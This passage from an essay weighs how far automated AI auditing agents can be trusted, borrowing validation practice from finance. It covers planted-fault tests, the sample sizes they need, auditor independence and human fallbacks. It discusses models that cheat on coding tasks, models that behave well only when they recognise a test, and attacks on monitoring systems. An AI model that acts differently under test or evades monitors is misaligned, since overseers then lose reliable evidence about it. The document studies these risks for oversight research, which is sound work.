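| Accountable signatory | A broker's chief executive | Could, if a person signs | Nobody can fine or dismiss an AI system |
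| Fallback to human review | Loans that TOTAL refers to an underwriter | Could, for flagged cases | Too few experts exist to repeat whole audits |

### Outcomes

The nearest thing to a backtest in alignment is a replay. OpenAI reran a small set of internal situations in which a model had misbehaved, this time with a new monitoring system in place. The new system caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be low in severity. Testing on real misconduct instead of planted faults is a considerable advantage, but a replay can include only misconduct that somebody noticed the first time, much as a lender has repayment data only for people it lent to.

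Severe failures are harder to rule out from experience. To show with 95% confidence that a model has less than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, a developer would need 299 independent years of use across its models without a catastrophe. With ten models in use at a time, that would take 30 years, and by then none of the original models would still be in use. This method would also reveal the danger only after a catastrophe had happened.

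Developers can study lesser misconduct instead, because it happens much more often. That helps if the same flaws cause both minor and severe misconduct. If a model would behave well until it had a chance to do something drastic, its record on minor matters would be misleading.

### Testing an auditing agent on planted faults

Planted faults are the most practical way to measure what an auditing agent misses. Suppose an approver will accept an agent only if a test shows, at 95% confidence, that it misses no more than 5% of planted misconduct. If the agent must make no mistakes at all, the test needs 59 independent cases, because an agent that missed 5% would pass with a probability of

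$$0.95^{59} \approx 4.8\%$$

This test is too harsh on good agents. One that really missed only 2% would get through all 59 cases just 30% of the time. A larger test can allow a few misses and still exclude bad agents:

| Misses allowed | Independent cases needed | Chance that an agent with a 2% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 4 | 181 | 70% |
| 9 | 311 | 90% |

A test of 311 cases would be reasonable. The best agents in AuditBench failed to identify the planted behaviour nearly half the time, so they would almost certainly not pass.

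The cases also have to be independent. AuditBench's 56 models contain only 14 behaviours, each trained in four ways, and an agent that misses a behaviour in one version is likely to miss it in another. If $m$ is the number of versions of each behaviour and $\rho$ is the correlation between results on them, then $n$ cases are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With four versions and a correlation of 0.5, 311 cases are worth about 124. The tester would need about 780 models covering 195 different behaviours to make up for this. Running the agent that many times is easy, since the AuditBench researchers ran theirs 11,648 times. Inventing 195 different kinds of hidden misconduct and training models to have them is probably the harder part.

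The tester must also include clean models, so that an agent can't pass by accusing every model.

Suppose an agent passes, and a developer uses it to test a new model that cheats in 10% of the sessions it doesn't identify as tests. The agent runs 30 sessions and detects any cheating that occurs. If the model identifies none of the sessions as tests, the chance that the agent finds no cheating is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If the model identifies 90% of the sessions as tests and doesn't cheat in those, it cheats in only 1% of sessions overall, and the chance that the agent finds no cheating rises to 0.99³⁰, or about 74%.

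The agent's miss rate has risen from 4% to 74%, although its skill has not changed. Running ten times as many sessions would bring the rate back down to about 5%, but extra sessions would not help if the model recognised every test.

The 311 planted faults would not have revealed this if the models containing them misbehaved whether or not they recognised a test. A tester could train some of the models to misbehave only when nothing suggests they are being tested, then measure how much worse the agent does on those models. This would be a better examination of the agent, but it relies on the tester's guess about which clues a real model uses to recognise a test.

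People can also try to evade a check. METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Such an attack doesn't produce a miss rate, because the attackers pick cases they think the check will miss, but it can show that a low miss rate on ordinary planted faults is too optimistic.

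### Comparison with people, coverage and independence

An evaluator could compare agents with people by giving both the same 60 models to audit. If each model took a person a week, the human audits would take 60 person-weeks, or a few months for a small team.

The comparison should also record which faults people and agents each missed, since using both would add little if they missed the same ones.

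Checking coverage is partly bookkeeping. Anthropic could probably have found the transcripts missing from its search for break-ins by comparing the number of test sessions its partners had run with the number it searched. A company may also have models that an auditor doesn't know about. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can clear the public product while the company uses a riskier version internally, and at AAL-2 they want auditors to confirm that the tested model is the one in use.

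None of this covers the situations in which a model will act. Anthropic's auditor starts from about 1,150 written scenarios, and nobody knows what share of all relevant situations they represent.

Independence is both organisational and technical. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators that hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. These organisational rules resemble those for human validators and would not address the technical problem of an AI auditor that makes the same mistakes as its target.

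The obvious remedy is to use an auditor built on another developer's model, but that auditor may miss more if it is weaker than the target. In an experiment described in METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), one model watched another for signs that it was pursuing a second, hidden task, and accuracy depended on the two models' relative strength. If the same holds for audits, the developer with the strongest model would have to weigh a weaker outside auditor against a stronger one that is related to the target. It could use both, and plant faults to find out whether the outside auditor catches any that the related one misses.

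### Records, signatures and fallbacks

Records should be a strength of AI-run evaluation because the software can save every prompt and reply, while a human auditor's reasons may survive only in notes. The Frontier Model Forum reports that repeating an evaluation often reveals errors in how it was run, or results that depend on small changes in wording. An exact repeat is impossible because models vary from run to run, so the saved transcripts matter more than being able to rerun the test.

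The difficulty is that outsiders may not be able to read them. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify or disprove, and that outside evaluators should focus on producing and publishing evidence so that other scientists can judge both the evaluators and the companies. Cotra, who works at METR, admits that METR did not publish the prompts it used in its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

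Finance suggests that evidence doesn't have to be public to meet this condition. Banks don't publish their capital models, but a supervisor with the power to reject them can see everything. METR has sometimes had the same access, as when it reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage work (METR, March 2026). Neither supervision nor publication fully protects the American and European public, because the outsiders who see the evidence can't act on it and too little of it is public for people to judge for themselves.

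An accountable signatory is the easiest condition to meet, because a law could require one. A developer's chief executive could certify each year that its automated audits had been reviewed, as a broker's chief executive must for the software that blocks orders. The executive should know what share of test sessions the automated auditor examined and what share of planted faults it missed. Otherwise, the certificate could mean as little as JPMorgan's assurance about its 40 exchanges.

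Human review works as a fallback only if it isn't needed too often. If Anthropic's automated audit flagged 2% of its 2,300 sessions, one person could read those 46 transcripts in about a week, at an hour each. Repeating a whole investigation would take people much longer. METR's team needed 11 weeks to investigate one question at one company, and developers now release models every few weeks.

When a trading desk can no longer use its own model, the bank falls back on a more cautious standard calculation. A developer whose audit was inconclusive could similarly wait, by keeping its previous model in use or limiting what the new one may do. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, so waiting is possible, although each month of delay hurts a company more when its rivals don't wait.

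### A credit score doesn't try to pass

The most serious objection to borrowing from finance is that an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, whereas a credit-scoring model produces the same score whether or not anyone is validating it. Every method in the financial cases, from the backtest to the comparison with underwriters, assumes that the system being tested behaves normally during the test.

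Training makes this worse because, as Cotra points out, it is hard to tell whether a developer has only taught its models to do well on alignment tests. Suppose an audit finds that a model cheats on coding tasks, the developer trains it not to cheat, and the next audit finds no cheating. The model may have become honest, or it may have learned to avoid cheating only in situations that look like the audit. A bank's modeller would create a similar problem by adjusting a scorecard until it did well on the borrowers held back for testing. The usual fix is a second sample that the modeller never sees, and developers can likewise keep some audits out of training.

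The objection is not decisive, because people in finance also try to pass automated checks. Traders keep their orders below the level that triggers an alert, dishonest lenders resubmitted applications until the software accepted them, and banks had a reason to understate their value at risk. Regulators knew that traders would adapt to automated surveillance, but adopted it largely because people could not read the orders. They used it to find suspects, not to certify that everyone else was honest.

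That precedent supports using AI auditors to look for misconduct much more than it supports treating a clean audit as proof of alignment. Traders also face punishment if an investigator catches them years later, and it is doubtful that this prospect restrains an AI model in the same way.

Human reviewers performed poorly in some of these cases. The underwriters in Freddie Mac's study missed about half of the loans that went bad, and JPMorgan's model reviewers approved a spreadsheet that divided by the wrong number. If human auditors would miss 60% of hidden faults in AI models, an agent that missed 50% would be an improvement, even though it would fail the 311-case test by a wide margin. Unless agents are compared with human auditors, nobody knows whether a strict standard for agents would protect the public or merely preserve a worse human check.

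Delegation can also start where mistakes do little harm. FHA let software accept borrowers but never reject them, because a person would review everyone it did not accept. For a new AI model, rejection is the safer decision to automate, so a developer could let an AI agent's audit delay a release but not approve one. Suppose one of 20 new models is dangerous, and the agent has a 50% miss rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. On average, it would delay about two safe models, and it would have an even chance of stopping the dangerous one. If it missed the dangerous model, the developer would be no worse off than without the agent, provided staff still examined every model as carefully as before.

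Starting small would also produce some of the missing evidence. If an agent reviewed routine coding work for a year, people could check a sample of its thousands of decisions. Good results would support giving it more routine work, but they would provide little evidence about a release decision, where the misconduct that matters most is rare and the model has the most reason to behave well while someone is watching.
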